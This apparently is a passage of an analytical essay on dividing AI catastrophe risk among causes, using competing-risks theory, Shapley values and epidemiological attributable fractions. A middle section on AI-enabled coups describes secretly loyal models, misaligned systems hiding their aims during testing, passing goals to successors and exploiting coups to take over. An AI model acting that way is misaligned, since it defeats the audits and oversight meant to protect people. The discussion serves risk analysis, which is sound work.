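The hundred-futures example lists the causes each catastrophe needed, so the effect of removing a cause can be calculated by adding up the catastrophes that needed it. Without misalignment, for example, 65 of the catastrophes would not have happened, and total risk would fall from 10% to 3.5%.

| What someone removes | Catastrophes prevented | Total risk left |
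|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 20 + 40 + 5 = 65 | 3.5% |
| Misuse | 10 + 15 + 5 = 30 | 7% |
| Structural causes | 10 + 40 + 15 = 65 | 3.5% |
| Misalignment and structural causes | 90 | 1% |
| Misalignment and misuse | 90 | 1% |
| Misuse and structural causes | 80 | 2% |

The effects of removing one cause at a time add up to 65 + 30 + 65, or 160, though there are only 100 catastrophes. The 40 futures with a single cause count once each, and the 60 joint cases count twice. The excess of 60 is therefore exactly the number of joint cases. (A future that needed all three causes would count three times and add two to the excess, but the example has none.)

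Removing two causes together prevents fewer catastrophes than the sum of their separate figures. Removing either misalignment or structural causes alone prevents 65 catastrophes, but removing both prevents 90, because 40 catastrophes are counted in both figures. Once misalignment is removed, removing structural causes prevents only another 25.

All of these figures assume that preventing one catastrophe makes the world safe, but a second might still occur. The section "Catastrophes that forestall one another" covers this possibility.

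### How well founded the first premise is

Writers on AI risk largely agree that its causes combine. Sienicki and Sienicki describe misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment as "distinct but interacting pathways". Grey and Segerie expect that pressure to deploy quickly will worsen misalignment, and think such connections help explain why isolated safety measures are often not enough.

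Grey and Segerie treat race dynamics as a "risk amplifier" rather than as one of their three categories of risk. Amplifiers, which also include accidents, corporate indifference and failures to coordinate, make every kind of risk more likely and more severe. Grey and Segerie would probably classify the racing company's release of a suspect model as misalignment amplified by a race, whereas in the hundred-futures example the race counts as a second cause.

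A catastrophe that happens in the presence of an amplifier may have happened without it. In the example, leaving misuse aside, misalignment leads to 60 catastrophes, of which 20 would have happened without any structural cause. The other 40 are joint cases, which need both causes. Structural causes therefore triple the number of catastrophes, and two thirds of the total are joint cases. If structural causes had raised the number by only a tenth, about 9% would be joint cases. An estimate of how much a race multiplies the risk from misalignment therefore also gives the share of the resulting catastrophes that need both, provided that the race never prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened.

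The literature contains very little on the size of that multiplier. Scott Alexander's estimates suggest one rough answer. He puts the chance of hostile AI at 20%, but would put it at 50% in a more careless world. In that world, 30 of the 50 percentage points, or three fifths of the catastrophes, would have needed the extra carelessness.

There is less evidence on combinations of misuse and misalignment. The corrupted training run and the recruited accomplice are both plausible scenarios, but neither Grey and Segerie nor Shah and colleagues estimate how common such cases would be.

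Some catastrophes could have only one of the three causes. Sienicki and Sienicki note that misuse may begin with a system that works exactly as intended, such as an obedient system in the hands of a sect, and that people can do severe harm with systems that have little autonomy. Many catastrophes therefore seem to need more than one cause, but it would be wrong to say that all do, and the argument doesn't apply to the 40 futures in the example that needed a single cause. Any rule that credits those futures to their one cause, and divides each joint case only among the causes it needed, must give misalignment between 20 and 65 of the 100 futures, misuse between 10 and 30, and structural causes between 10 and 65.

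### Contributions without a common unit

The claim about contributions is too strong. If a nine-litre bucket overflows after one hose delivers seven litres and another delivers three, the overflow needed both hoses, yet 70% of the water came from one of them. So an outcome can sometimes be divided among its causes even when it needed all of them. The two men's contributions in Lewontin's mortar example can't be divided because their work has no common unit.

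A few AI catastrophes might resemble the bucket. A sect could release diseases that kill 70% of humanity while a misaligned system independently destroys the food supply of the other 30%. If the survivors of either attack alone could have rebuilt civilisation, extinction required both attacks, and deaths provide a common unit for comparing them. Someone could still object that the last deaths mattered more because they turned a recoverable disaster into extinction. But most of the joint cases in the hundred-futures example resemble the mortar and the bricks. There is no common unit for comparing a model's hidden goal with a rival's release expected in a month, or a thief's intentions with a weak password.

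Philosophers have nevertheless tried to say when one event is more of a cause than another. Alexander Kaiserman's thesis *Cause and Context* (2016) studied how the meaning of causal claims depends on context. His later work on degrees of causation distinguishes two families of measures. Dependence measures treat causes as things that make a difference, so a cause ranks higher the more the effect depended on it. Production measures treat causes as jointly sufficient for the effect and assess how much each contributed to producing it.

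The bucket's overflow depended completely on each hose, so a simple dependence measure gives the hoses equal shares, while a production measure can give a larger share to the one that delivered more water. The racing company case has no quantity like water to measure, so a production measure is hard to apply there.

A dependence measure can still rank the causes if their necessity is a matter of degree. Suppose the company's model was certain to take over if the managers released it at once. If they had waited six months, the chance of a takeover would still have been 20%, because the repair might have failed. If the model had been aligned, the chance would have been zero. Haste then raised the probability by 80 percentage points and misalignment raised it by 100, so in a clear sense misalignment was more of a cause.

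This answers people who say that comparisons between necessary causes are meaningless, but it doesn't divide the catastrophe between the causes, because 80% and 100% add up to 180%. A forecaster could scale them down to 44% and 56%, but nothing in the events requires that rule, and another would give different numbers. The ranking also depends on the alternative used for comparison. If the alternative is a model with slightly better goals, rather than a fully aligned one, misalignment might make less of a difference than haste.

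Biology and law have had similar trouble comparing causes. Northcott, who extends Lewontin's critique, argues that the analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring the strength of causes but that a better measure is available. In *Causal Comparisons*, Strassfeld examines the different things people can mean by calling one cause more important than another, and asks whether courts could use such comparisons to apportion legal responsibility. Unlike a court, which has to settle on a figure because somebody has to pay, a forecaster can leave a jointly caused catastrophe undivided.

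The premise therefore needs to be narrowed to cases where the causes act jointly and have no common unit. In those cases, no fact determines a single correct set of contributions that adds up to 100%. This is probably true of most of the combinations of causes that worry people about AI.

### Shares that don't measure contributions

Even with the narrower wording, the argument depends on the claim that a share presupposes a fact about how much each cause contributed, which is true on only one of the three readings of "share".

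Sorting catastrophes requires a convention. Grey and Segerie sort risks by who or what bears "primary responsibility", in order to find points where people could intervene, and they say they chose their categories to help explanation. Andrew Critch's priority rule for loss of control is another convention. These conventions are neither true nor false, but forecasters who share one can still disagree about how many catastrophes would fall under each heading, which is a matter of fact. If having several necessary causes made catastrophes impossible to sort, it would also rule out ordinary death statistics, since every death has many necessary causes.

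The weakness of sorting is that readers may infer more from a label than the convention supports. A forecaster who puts all 40 joint cases of misalignment and structural causes under misalignment can report a misalignment share of 60% or more. Readers may then assume that better institutions could prevent at most the remaining 40%, when the figure in the example is 65%.

Estimating a removal effect doesn't require dividing the risk among causes either, because a catastrophe that needs several causes can count in full for each. But it has to be clear what removing the cause would involve. Levine argues that the share of disease that would disappear without a risk factor means little unless someone can describe an intervention that removes the factor's effect and changes nothing else. For example, persuading people to eat less and exercise more could reduce obesity, as could widespread liposuction,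 but the two would affect death rates differently.

Ending the race between AI companies raises the same difficulty. A treaty that limits the pace of development might also improve security and so prevent some thefts. A merger of all the leading companies would end the race too, but it would give one group of executives far more power to misuse. The 65 in the example describes an idealised case in which structural causes vanish and everything else stays the same, so it doesn't measure the effect of either policy. A forecaster who quotes such a number ought to say which real-world change it approximates.

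When the causes of a joint catastrophe can't be measured in a common unit, only the reading of shares as contributions is affected. If someone says that misalignment contributed half of the total risk, and means this as a quantity in the world, the claim has no definite meaning unless they name a rule for splitting such catastrophes among their causes. The section "Rules for assigning a catastrophe to a cause" compares the candidate rules.

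Total risk can be divided among combinations of causes, so the conclusion that it has no true division also goes too far. Lee and Wu divide deaths from oesophageal cancer this way. When they consider five major risk factors one at a time, the shares add up to 115.8%, which seems to leave no room for other causes. When they give each combination its own category, single factors account for 41.9%, combinations of two or more for about 32.7%, and everything else for 25.4%. The six groups in the hundred-futures example are the same kind of division, and they don't require anyone to decide whether misalignment or haste contributed more in any group.

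Forecasters rarely publish numbers for combinations of causes, and readers can't calculate them from removal effects alone. For the cancer deaths, Lee and Wu had to assume that the risk factors occur independently and multiply one another's effects. Under the same assumptions, removal effects of 65%, 30% and 65% would mean that about 13 of the 100 catastrophes needed all three causes and about 9 needed none. The example has no catastrophes of either kind. About 30 would need both misalignment and structural causes but not misuse, compared with 40 in the example.

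## Catastrophes that forestall one another

Removing misalignment from the hundred-futures example saves 65 futures only if no other catastrophe strikes them by 2100. In a world that escapes a misaligned system in 2040, a sect could still release its diseases during the next sixty years. If another catastrophe would strike 13 of the 65 futures, removing misalignment saves only 52, and total risk falls to 4.8% instead of 3.5%.

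Statisticians who study causes of death call this competing risks. Someone who dies of a heart attack at 60 can't die of cancer at 65, so the number of cancer deaths depends partly on how many people heart disease kills first. A cure for heart disease would raise the number of cancer deaths even if cancer became no more dangerous.

### One forecast, three answers

A forecaster might consider two pathways, a takeover by misaligned AI and a disease that somebody designs with AI, and give each a 25.5% chance of striking first by 2100. Total risk is then 51%, and each pathway accounts for half of it. The forecast doesn't determine how much risk would remain if the takeover became impossible, because that depends on how often the disease would still have struck by 2100 in the futures where the takeover came first.

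If the two pathways are independent, each would cause a catastrophe in 30% of futures without the other. Out of 1,000 futures, 90 (30% of 30%) would then have both catastrophes coming, 210 only the takeover and 210 only the disease. Each strikes first in half of the 90, so each causes the first catastrophe in 255 futures (210 + 45). Removing the takeover prevents catastrophe in the 210 futures that had no disease coming. In the 45 where the takeover would have struck first, the disease still arrives later, so 300 catastrophes remain.

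Perhaps whenever one catastrophe was prevented, the other would happen instead, because the same carelessness allows both. Removing the takeover would then save none of the 510 bad futures. Or perhaps the other would never happen instead, for example because the takeover requires fast progress in AI and the disease requires slow progress. Removing the takeover would then save all 255 futures in which it occurs.

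| Would the other catastrophe have followed? | Risk left after removing one pathway | Fall, in percentage points | Fall as a share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 25.5% | 25.5 | 50% |
| As often as independence implies | 30% | 21 | 41% |
| Always | 51% | 0 | 0% |

The removal effects of the two pathways add up to 100%, 82% or 0% of total risk. Joint cases push such sums above 100% and pre-emption pulls them below it. Because the two can offset each other, a forecaster whose removal effects add up to exactly 100% may still expect a lot of both.

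Tsiatis (1975) proved a general version of this in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*. For each cause of death, he imagined the age at which an animal would die if that cause were the only one. An observer sees only the earliest of these ages and its cause. Tsiatis showed that any such set of observations fits a model in which the causes are independent, and also infinitely many in which they are not. Even perfect records of when and why each animal died are not enough to work out how long animals would live without one of the causes. Similarly, a forecaster could publish first-strike probabilities for every year until 2100 without settling which row of the table is right.

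Researchers had sometimes assumed independence, found that their model reproduced the observed deaths, and taken this as a good sign. Tsiatis pointed out that the agreement confirms nothing, since some independent model will always fit. In his example of two diseases, the chance that an animal would survive the first disease past age t₁ and the second past age t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂).

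The last term links the diseases, so that animals that can survive one for longer tend to die sooner from the other. If only the first disease existed, the chance of surviving past age 10 would be exp(−1), or 37%. An analyst with perfect records who assumed the diseases were independent would calculate exp(−2), or 14%, and greatly overestimate how deadly the first disease is on its own.

The records do set limits. In *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, Bedford and Meilijson discuss a machine that can fail in two ways, and credit Peterson with the bounds on how likely each kind of failure would be if it were the only one possible. In the example above, the bounds are the top and bottom rows of the table. If removing one pathway leaves the other unchanged, it lowers the total risk by somewhere between zero and the full probability that the removed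 pathway would have struck first.

More data can sometimes narrow this range. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which information about how individuals differ makes the answer recoverable. But that requires many individuals to compare, and there is only one human civilisation. Forecasters have to use their judgement about mechanisms instead, which is close to what Tsiatis recommended for biology. He quoted a colleague who asked whether people with a certain heart disease are more likely than others to die of pneumonia. A forecaster could similarly ask whether a world that had narrowly avoided a misaligned takeover would be more likely than other worlds to suffer an engineered pandemic.

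The answer hardly matters when total risk is low and the pathways are roughly independent. With two equal pathways and a total risk of 10%, removing one leaves about 5.1%, almost the same as the 5% that subtraction gives. The answer matters a great deal when total risk is high, as in Andrew Critch's estimate of 85%. If the futures that end in loss of control are otherwise like the rest, preventing loss of control would still leave a 77% chance that gradual replacement kills everyone. Total risk would fall by only 8 points, about a tenth, although loss of control has a 41% share.

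### Backup causes

In one possible future, a misaligned model takes over in March, while a sect has diseases ready to release in June. Removing both dangers would save everyone, but removing only the model would leave the diseases to kill everyone, and removing only the sect would not prevent the takeover.

This is the reverse of a joint case, which removal effects count twice. They don't count a case with a backup at all, so somebody who ranked dangers by their removal effects would give both the model and the sect a zero, and might ignore each because of the other.

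Whether a cause has a backup can depend on how broadly the cause is defined. In the story of the racing companies, the rival's model might have been just as dangerous as the leader's. If so, repairing only the leader's model would not have prevented the catastrophe, but a method that repaired every misaligned model would have. Each company may therefore be right that restraint with its own model alone would make no difference.

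### Takeover by people and takeover by AI

One dispute about AI risk is over whether a takeover by a few people might pre-empt a takeover by AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a country. It considers systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. Dictators today depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order, but sufficiently advanced AI could replace them all.

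Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could make coups easier. First, military and government systems might be openly loyal to one leader. A president could argue, for instance, that the armed forces' robots should obey their commander-in-chief. Second, AI systems might be secretly loyal. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones until some of them were running military equipment. Third, a few people might keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack while their opponents had only weaker ones.

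Davidson thinks a tenth of the military's AI systems would be enough for a coup if they were loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing in a constitutional crisis. In his interview with AXRP, he drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's account of military coups, in which soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side, so a coup succeeds once they all believe it already has.

A misaligned system that wanted power could use many of the same routes. It too could hide its aims during testing, pass them on to its successors and wait until it controlled weapons. The main difference is that it would seize power for itself rather than for someone else. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before models can scheme on their own account. A company could devote a huge research effort to teaching a model to pass particular tests, whereas a scheming model would have to work out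 its situation by itself and pass tests that nobody had prepared it for.

The two dangers also affect each other before either occurs. A president who knew that AI was misaligned would be unwise to give it an army, so obvious misalignment deters coups. Davidson accepted that solving alignment would make this kind of coup more likely if everybody would otherwise know that it was unsolved. Removing one danger would then increase the other, so Peterson's bounds would no longer apply. If the misalignment were hidden, however, it would not deter the president.

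Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, hoped that company heads would be deterred too, because anyone who can build a secretly loyal model has reason to fear that the model is secretly loyal to itself. Davidson was not convinced. The company might have sophisticated tests that it had never taught the model to pass, he argued, or it might already have accepted the risk of misalignment when it decided to deploy the model. He did agree that a company worried about misalignment would be slower to push its systems into the military, which would make a coup harder.

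### The one-tenth argument

The forum post that presented the study, *AI-enabled coups*, argued for preventing coups partly because the problem is neglected, and claimed that the argument holds even if human takeover is only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. A commenter objected that, on this assumption, a human takeover might be the best thing that could happen to humanity, because it would end the race that creates most of the risk of AI takeover and so replace a terrible outcome with a much milder one.

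The objection is easier to assess with some algebra. Let an AI takeover cost 1, meaning nearly all the value of the future, and let a human takeover cost s, here 0.1. Avoiding both costs nothing. Now suppose that something causes additional human takeovers, in futures where AI would otherwise have taken over with probability q. Each additional human takeover adds a loss of s and avoids an expected loss of q, so that

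change in expected loss = s − q.

Expected loss falls whenever q is greater than s, which is 10% here. If q is 20%, for example, 100 additional human takeovers cause as much loss as 10 AI takeovers but prevent 20.

The commenter thought that most people who have considered AI risk carefully put the chance of AI takeover above 10%. But q is the chance of AI takeover in the particular futures that a human takeover displaces. As the commenter acknowledged, q equals the overall chance only if human takeovers displace AI takeovers and good outcomes in proportion to how common each is.

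Finnveden, one of the study's co-authors, replied that AI-assisted coups probably displace good outcomes much more often than they displace AI takeover. Someone who attempts such a coup has to trust the AI to seize power, and can't easily have people monitor it, because most people oppose the plan. A misaligned AI would then have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. If it hands the power to the plotter instead, alignment was probably going well, and AI would have been unlikely to take over anyway.

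An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose someone could attempt a coup in each of 100 futures, and AI would take over in 20 of them if nobody did. If every attempt succeeds and humans stay in charge, the loss falls from 20 to 10, as the objection implies. But if AI systems exploit the coup to take over in 18 of those 20 futures, and the plotters win in the other 82, the loss rises from 20 to 26.2 (18 + 8.2). Only 2 of the 82 human takeovers displaced an AI takeover, so q is about 2%, well below the threshold, even though the overall risk of AI takeover was 20%.

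Finnveden's reply seems to defeat the objection as the commenter stated it, because the objection holds only if the two risks are unrelated, and a coup is a severe test of alignment. However, the reply depends on misaligned systems seizing the opportunity at once.

### Rulers whom AI later displaces

Finnveden agreed with the commenter that AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup. Another participant, apparently Davidson, doubted this because a coup in one country would leave the international race going, and a misaligned system that had found a human leader useful for taking over the United States might keep using that leader while it gathered more power. A coup would also suggest that alignment work had been neglected. Almost nobody wants a coup, and there are practical ways to prevent one, such as security and checks for hidden loyalties. A world that neglected those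 has probably neglected basic work on alignment as well.

Finnveden answered that such a coup would require very capable AI. A country with a big lead could then probably end the international race too, and leaders willing to seize power at home would probably be willing to end it. He conceded that this argument fails if the race is very close.

This disagreement can be included in the algebra as r, the probability that AI later displaces the human ruler. The expected loss from a human takeover is then s(1 − r) + r, ignoring any harm the ruler does before losing power. With s at 0.1, the threshold for q rises from 10% to 19% if r is 10%, and to 37% if r is 30%. If the coup leaves AI takeover as likely as before, r equals q and no value of q below 100% is high enough. Evidence that the world is neglectful therefore doesn't clearly support the objection, because it suggests that both q and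 r are higher than Finnveden thinks.

Davidson and colleagues had already noted in the study that a coup with deceptively misaligned AI might well succeed for a while, until the AI systems seized power themselves. Finnveden asked whether this should count as a human or an AI takeover if the systems were almost certain to win in the end and were keeping the leader only for convenience. He noted that the label doesn't change how much a coup ultimately reduces the chance that AI ends up in charge.

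The shares depend on how forecasters count cases in which one takeover follows another. Suppose that AI seizes power directly in 60 of 100 cases and people do so in the other 40, but that AI later displaces the human rulers in 15 of those 40. AI takeover's share is 60% if a forecaster counts who took over first and 75% if the forecaster counts who ends up in charge. Two forecasters who agree on every event can therefore give human coups different shares, one 40% and the other 25%.

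### How bad a human takeover would be

The one-tenth figure was a concession for the sake of argument. Davidson has argued that one person's takeover of the world might be even worse than AI takeover. When the ruler keeps power, the threshold for q equals s, so it would be 50% if human takeover were half as bad as AI takeover. If the two were equally bad, no additional human takeover could lower the expected loss, and if human takeover were worse, each one would raise it.

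There are serious reasons to expect a bad ruler. Filan and Davidson agreed that people willing to seize a country are probably more aggressive than most. AI developers, by contrast, at least try to train their systems to be honest and considerate. Human rulers have always needed allies, which has limited what they could do. Davidson and colleagues think AI could let a ruler replace even the closest allies, leading to an unprecedented concentration of power and possibly to atrocities. The ruler might also stay in power indefinitely by having AI systems pursue the same goals far into the future.

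On the other hand, a misaligned system might kill everyone, while most rulers would share some ordinary human values and want at least some people to survive. Scott Alexander sees little reason for a secure dictator to be brutal. The comparison depends on what sort of person takes power and what goals a misaligned system has. Nobody has good evidence about either, so the figure of one tenth is far from established.

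The effects of a coup also depend on how powerful the country is. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a coup in a weak country would be a tragedy for its people but might matter little to the very long-term future. A coup in the country leading the world in AI could have much wider effects. He thinks American companies would normally compete to sell AI abroad, and that many Americans would not want to dominate friendly countries. But a dictator could force the companies to charge extortionate prices and use the country's lead to control the rest of the world.

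### Safeguards against both

The one-tenth argument also has limited implications for preventing coups. If s is 0.1, a safeguard that prevents ten lasting human takeovers does more good than harm unless it causes more than one additional AI takeover. Finnveden thought safeguards would vary a lot in how they affected the risk of AI takeover. He welcomed the possibility that governments worried about coups would insist on many more audits of AI systems for hidden aims, but expected that some other measures could make AI takeover more likely.

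The participant, apparently Davidson, argued that measures against coups don't typically have this side effect. Audits can find a model's hidden loyalty to a person or hidden goals of its own. Security that stops employees from tampering with a model also makes it harder for a misaligned system to pass its goals on to its successors. Clear rules for military AI reduce the opportunities for takeover by people or by AI. Openness about what AI systems can do and how companies use their computing power probably helps too, though someone who trusted one company to win the race and solve alignment might disagree.

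Preventing coups could also reduce the risk of AI takeover in more general ways. If the winner of the race can't seize a country, there is less to gain from winning and less to fear from losing. Misaligned systems would also find it harder to divide and rule by offering ambitious people more power, a strategy the participant compared with that of the conquistadors. Plotting a coup might itself involve dangerous steps, such as training AI to deceive auditors or carrying out an AI adviser's plan without fully understanding it.

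The main exception is a single national AI project. The same participant guessed that centralising development would lower the risk from misalignment but make a human takeover more likely. Davidson, however, told AXRP he thought a very carefully designed central project could be safer against coups than the present situation, in which little constrains the companies, but that several regulated projects would probably be safer still. Two independent companies could check each other's models for secret loyalties, and one company's system could have the power to shut down a robot controlled by the other's system.

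## Rules for assigning a catastrophe to a cause

An attribution rule is a procedure for assigning each catastrophe, or fractions of it, to causes. A forecaster might attribute a takeover to whoever took over first or to whoever ended up in charge. In the example where AI displaced some of the human rulers who had seized power before it, AI takeover's share was 60% under the first rule and 75% under the second. Forecasters rarely state which rule they use. Lawyers, doctors, epidemiologists and reactor engineers have their own attribution rules, most of which carry over to AI risk fairly easily. In the hundred-futures example, these rules attribute between 20 and 65 of the 100 futures to misalignment.

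Results below are always in the order misalignment, misuse, structural causes.

### Rules that name one cause

Under a last-actor rule, whoever took the final step before the damage is to blame. Courts similarly look for the proximate cause of a harm, a cause connected with it closely enough to make someone liable. The proximate cause need not be the last event, but courts often excuse people whose carelessness gave a stranger the chance to do deliberate wrong.

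A forecaster can assign an AI catastrophe to the last person who deliberately did harm. If nobody did, the forecaster assigns it to the AI system that misbehaved, and if no system misbehaved, to structural causes. If a terrorist group steals a badly guarded model and uses it to cause a catastrophe, the case is misuse. If managers recklessly rush out a suspect model but mean no harm, it is misalignment. Only the 10 futures in which no agent went wrong remain under structural causes, and the resulting split is 60, 30, 10.

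The five futures that needed both misalignment and misuse are hard to assign. In the story of the employee who wanted a model to rob banks for him, the model acted last, so a strictly chronological rule would assign 65 futures to misalignment, 25 to misuse and 10 to structural causes. The rule used here assigns the five to misuse because the employee was the last person to do deliberate harm.

According to WHO's *Cause of death*, an international conference agreed in 1948 to tabulate deaths by their underlying cause, meaning the one that led to the others. For accidents and violence, the underlying cause is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. If a man breaks his hip in a fall and dies of pneumonia in hospital, his death should be counted as caused by the fall.

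The equivalent for AI is to attribute each catastrophe to the earliest condition it needed. The race began before the suspect model came up for release, and the pressure to ship came before the theft, so structural causes get all 65 of the futures that needed them. The employee tampered with the training before the model had its unwanted goal, so the same five futures again count as misuse. The resulting split is 20 for misalignment, 15 for misuse and 65 for structural causes.

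The earliest cause of a catastrophe is hard to identify. WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* has eight steps for finding the starting point of a fatal sequence and four more for modifying it, but AI risk has no comparable rules. A race between companies has causes of its own, such as what investors expect, and those have causes too, so a forecaster has to say how far back to go. The order in which causes arise also affects the shares. If the race had begun only after training gave the model its hidden goal, the 40 futures that needed both would count as misalignment, and misalignment's share would be 60 instead of 20.

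Both rules are priority rules, like the one Andrew Critch used for loss of control. A forecaster ranks the causes and assigns each catastrophe to the highest-ranked cause that was necessary for it. The last-actor ranking is misuse, misalignment, structure, and the earliest-condition ranking is structure, misuse, misalignment. In the same hundred futures, structural causes get 65% of the risk when ranked first, because they are assigned every future in which they were necessary, and 10% when ranked last, because they are assigned only the futures in which no other cause was necessary.

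A more cautious forecaster might credit a cause only when it was the sole cause, as Lee and Wu did with their category for smoking alone. This assigns 20, 10 and 10 futures to the three causes and leaves 60 unassigned. Anyone who accepts the table of futures would have to accept those 40 assignments, but the rule leaves out the cases that people argue about. Scaling the three numbers up to 50%, 25% and 25% would hide this gap, because the percentages would describe only the futures with one cause.

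### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked on a similar problem in game theory, that of dividing what a group achieves together among its members. In his solution, the members join one at a time, and each gets credit for what they add. That amount depends on who has already joined, so he averaged it over all possible orders. Likewise, a cause's Shapley share is the effect it adds, averaged over all the orders in which the causes could be introduced.

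The calculation starts from the number of catastrophes that would happen if only some of the causes existed. Misalignment alone produces 20, misuse alone 10 and structural causes alone 10. Misalignment and misuse together produce 20 + 10 + 5, or 35. Misalignment and structural causes together produce 20 + 10 + 40, or 70. Misuse and structural causes together produce 10 + 10 + 15, or 35. All three together produce 100.

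Three causes can be added in six orders. If misuse comes first, for example, it adds 10 catastrophes. Misalignment then adds 25, and structural causes add the remaining 65.

| Order of arrival | Misalignment adds | Misuse adds | Structure adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, misuse, structure | 20 | 15 | 65 |
| Misalignment, structure, misuse | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Misuse, misalignment, structure | 25 | 10 | 65 |
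| Misuse, structure, misalignment | 65 | 10 | 25 |
| Structure, misalignment, misuse | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Structure, misuse, misalignment | 65 | 25 | 10 |
| Sum | 255 | 120 | 225 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 42.5 | 20 | 37.5 |

Each priority rule corresponds to one row of this table, and the Shapley share is the average of all the rows. The top row is the earliest-condition result, and the row that begins "Structure, misalignment" is the last-actor result.

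The general formula groups together the orders in which the same causes have already arrived. Let v(C) be the number of catastrophes when only the causes in the set C exist, let c be the number of causes in C, and let n be the number of causes altogether. The Shapley share of cause i is then

Σ [c! (n − c − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(C with i added) − v(C)],

where the sum runs over every set C of the other causes, including the empty one. For misalignment the weights are 1/3 when nothing else has arrived, 1/6 for each case where one other cause has, and 1/3 when both have. The sum is 20/3 + 25/6 + 60/6 + 65/3, which is 42.5.

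When each catastrophe is listed with the causes it needed, as in this example, dividing every joint case equally among its causes is a shortcut to the same result. Misalignment gets its own 20, plus half of 40 and half of 5. Price and MacNicoll (2015), in *Multiple Interacting Risk Factors*, found the same equivalence for disease risks and concluded that the real problem is choosing a meaningful set of weights.

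Besides equal weights, Price and MacNicoll discuss weights proportional to the risk from each factor on its own. Misalignment alone causes twice as many catastrophes in the example as structural causes alone, so proportional weights would assign it two thirds of the 40 futures they share. The resulting split would be about 50, 19, 31. A forecaster who says that half of the risk is misalignment could therefore be right under proportional weights and wrong under equal ones, and the futures themselves give no basis for choosing between the two.

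### The same average in epidemiology

Epidemiologists reached the Shapley share by asking about removal. Eide and Gefeller introduced two measures in 1995, the sequential and the average attributable fraction, which Ferguson, O’Connell and O’Donnell (2020), in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions*, restate in causal terms. A sequential fraction is the further fall in disease from removing one risk factor after some others have already gone:

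(risk without the earlier factors − risk without those and this one) ÷ total risk.

In the hundred-futures example, removing structural causes lowers total risk from 10% to 3.5%, and then removing misalignment lowers it to 1%. Misalignment's sequential fraction in that order is (3.5 − 1) ÷ 10, or 25%. The fraction is 65% (the ordinary removal effect) if misalignment is removed first and 20% (the sole-cause figure) if it is removed last. The average attributable fraction is the mean of the sequential fractions over all orders of removal. Here it equals the Shapley share, because removing causes in one order reverses the steps of adding them in the opposite order.

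*Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* repeats an example from Eide and Gefeller in which smoking accounted for 41.2% of chronic cough, and smoking and workplace dust together accounted for 51.2%. If smoking is counted first, dust gets the remaining 10.0%. Averaging each factor's share over the possible orders removes the dependence on order, and the averages add up to the joint figure. The article also quotes a criticism that such estimates assume the complete elimination of a risk factor. That assumption is at least as doubtful for competition between AI companies as it is for smoking.

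Ferguson and colleagues point out that removing one factor can change how common another is, as a better diet lowers blood pressure. They write that calculations of sequential fractions usually allow for the cases that an earlier step has prevented but ignore this effect, and can be biased as a result. A forecaster who has separate probabilities for a race and for misaligned models has the same problem, because ending the race would probably leave fewer misaligned models. The example avoids this problem only because it lists what each future needed.

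The number of possible orders also grows quickly with the number of causes. Three causes of AI catastrophe need only the six rows above, but the ten risk factors for stroke that Ferguson and colleagues studied can be put in 3,628,800 orders. They averaged over a random sample of orders instead, and suggest using at least 1,000. Someone who wanted shares for all 24 risks in the MIT repository would have to sample too.

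### Sempere's case for Shapley values

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, argues that people who want to do good should measure their impact using Shapley values rather than by asking what would have happened without their involvement. That counterfactual measure is the same as the removal effect, so the argument is directly relevant to shares of risk.

In one of Sempere's examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that needs both gifts and does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that does 10. Each gift to the joint project has a counterfactual impact of 15 units, so two people who maximise their counterfactual impact choose that project and do 15 units of good in total instead of 20. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so maximising Shapley value leads them to the better choice.

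The counterfactual measure fails in the other direction when any one of several causes would have been enough. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so neither made a difference to whether we have it, and their counterfactual impacts add up to zero. Sempere also imagines ten people who each release a copy of the language model GPT-2, with all the damage coming from the first release. None of the ten makes a counterfactual difference, because the other nine would have released it anyway. The Shapley value assigns each of them a tenth of the damage. It would likewise assign half of the catastrophe to the misaligned model that takes over in March and half to the sect with diseases ready for June, whereas removal effects assign zero to both.

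One objection to Shapley values is that they can mislead when other participants' choices are already fixed. Suppose Bob has already paid for his half of the joint project and can't get the money back. Alice can now add 15 units by completing it or 10 by funding something else, but if she compares her Shapley values of 7.5 and 10, she picks the worse option. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected the idea that each participant has a share of a joint outcome, and held that we should ask what difference an act makes. The ten releasers may still have acted wrongly on Parfit's view, because an act can be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

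A defender of Shapley values can reply that Bob's gift is now part of the background. Alice is then the only player, so her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact. The reply works, but it makes shares depend on what a forecaster regards as settled. Someone who thinks nothing can change the structural causes would set aside the 10 futures that those causes produce alone and divide the other 90. Misalignment adds 60 if it is counted before misuse and 65 if it is counted after, so it gets 62.5, and misuse gets 27.5. Misalignment's share rises by 20 points even though the futures are unchanged.

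*Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) raises the further difficulty that the Shapley value ignores differences in effort. In its example, an altruistic project needs $1,000 and 100 hours of work. Peter Parasite hears of it and calls Anna Altruist, who supplies everything. Pamela Philanthropist hears of a similar project, calls Anna, and does half the work and pays half the cost. Sempere thinks Pamela deserves more credit than Peter, but the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit for their project, because each project needed both people. Likewise, if a catastrophe required both an employee's careless password and a gang that spent a year planning to exploit it, the employee and the gang would each be assigned half.

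### Responsibility and blame

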